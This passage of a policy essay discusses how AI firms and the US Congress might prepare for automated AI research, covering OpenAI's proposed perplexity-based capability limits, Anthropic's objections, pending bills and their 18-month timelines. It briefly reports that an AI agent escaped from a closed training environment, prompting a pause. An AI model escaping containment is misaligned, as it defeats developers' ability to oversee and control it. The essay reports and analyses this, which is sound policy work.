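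Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop, because in February it withdrew its unconditional promise to do so. Its policy provides for regular risk reports, with outside review and redactions. Automated research is also central to its business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

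OpenAI's framework again requires stronger security at High and a halt at Critical, but the company wrote in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It promised to slow down or stop if it could not make a system safe enough, though its own leaders would make that judgment.

Halting work on one model may do little to slow automated research. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing devoted to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent in a week, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the fall. An effective limit would therefore have to cover all the company's computing.

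### A shared limit and its yardstick

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down and for mandatory safety rules. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

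Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. Shared rules would keep careful developers from losing ground to competitors in this way. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

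Their suggested measure was perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI tests its models on private code kept out of their training and reports the logarithm of the perplexity, called the loss. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so a limit would need very precise measurement.

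Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and two main objections. He said that nobody can compare the companies' scores because each company tests its models on its own code. He also said that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities because their later training differed.

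An outside body could largely answer the first objection by testing every model on the same secret text. The second objection is more serious, particularly for automated research, which depends on skills that models gain after pretraining. It is a good argument against relying on perplexity alone, but not against agreeing on a limit. Kaplan also discussed placing external evaluators in the companies, an idea missing from both OpenAI essays. Any measure would need something like this, because otherwise each company would be evaluating its own models.

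### Eighteen months

A law could bind all the American developers at once. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what they would add:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
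- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act fits automated research best, because approval before release may come too late for a model that its developer is already using in-house. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. Subtracting 18 months from each possible arrival date gives the latest date on which Congress could pass it in time:

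| Assumed arrival | Latest date to pass the law | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | End of June 2026 | Five months too late |
| End of March 2028, OpenAI's target | End of September 2026 | Two months too late |
| Start of 2030 | Start of July 2028 | 19 months left |

If the AI Futures Project is right, the main measures would start too late even if Congress passed the bill tomorrow. If the capability arrives in 2030, Congress has time for hearings and amendments, but not for much delay after the bill passes. Officials were more than ten months late with the pathogen policy that President Trump ordered in 2025, and a similar delay here would reduce the 19 months to nine.

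Nobody knows which date is right, so it makes sense to start early with whatever can be done quickly. A new regulator would need time to hire staff, but a law requiring companies to report measurements they already make could take effect as soon as Congress passed it. OpenAI says it wants companies to be required to publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Reports alone wouldn't make anyone stop, but Congress could use them to see which row of the table applied.

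### What is present and what is missing

Automated research has a trigger that someone is responsible for acting on, the feature that best distinguished the prepared cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both defined one in advance, and Anthropic has acknowledged meeting its own. The remedy attached to the trigger is much weaker. More monitoring and better security are useful, but neither company has shown that they would be enough for a system that does most of its own research.

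No outside body has clear legal authority to overrule the developers the way browser makers could overrule certificate authorities. The US government has some power over them in practice, as it showed with its June order to Anthropic and the NSA's reported request to pause cryptography research. But officials improvised both measures, and neither was a plan for automated research.

An agreement on limits should be easier to reach and check while there are still few leading developers, but their rivalry makes it harder. Each company says it would accept limits that applied to everyone, yet each is trying to automate research before the others do. Chinese developers would also have to join or be far enough behind not to matter.

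### Where the comparison breaks down

AI's research ability rises by degrees, with no single missing piece. No experiment will settle when AI has become a researcher the way one settled Fermi's doubts about the chain reaction. Gradual progress gives more warning, since AI will be able to do an intern's work before a scientist's, and people can test safeguards on the weaker system. But it also lets people dispute whether any trigger has been met. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 runs from hardly any acceleration to far more than the threshold requires. On balance, gradual progress makes readiness harder, because a vague threshold is easy to move and lack of evidence was never the main problem in the earlier cases.

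The gradual change may also hide a sharp one. A nuclear chain reaction grows only if each fission causes, on average, more than one other. Similarly, AI progress could keep accelerating by itself if each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Otherwise, the acceleration will fade. Researchers do not yet know which will happen, and they might find out only after the acceleration is under way.

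The people who foresee automated research are also building it, which makes some preparation easier. Szilard had to persuade governments and other laboratories, whereas Pachocki and Kaplan work for companies that can change their own training methods within weeks. Their warnings are also hard to dismiss as ignorance. But they have more to lose by stopping than the biologists of 1974 had, and their companies control most of the evidence. It is therefore easier to prepare safeguards that let the work continue than ones that would stop it.

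An automated researcher might do a lot to help people prepare for its own arrival, which none of the earlier capabilities could do. OpenAI argues that it could work on safety, protect critical infrastructure and help defend against dangerous AI agents. This could make preparation much easier if developers assign enough of the early systems to such work and can check the results. Checking may take longer than the research itself, as it did with Claude's attack on a weakened version of AES. People would have to check even more carefully if a system they did not yet trust proposed a safety method.

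Help from automated researchers would also arrive at the same time as the danger, or only shortly before it. If AI progress doubled in speed, the 18 months before a law took effect would bring as much progress as three years used to. Automated researchers might design better safeguards in that time, but they could do much less to speed up preparation that needs other people's consent, such as passing a law or reaching an agreement with rivals.
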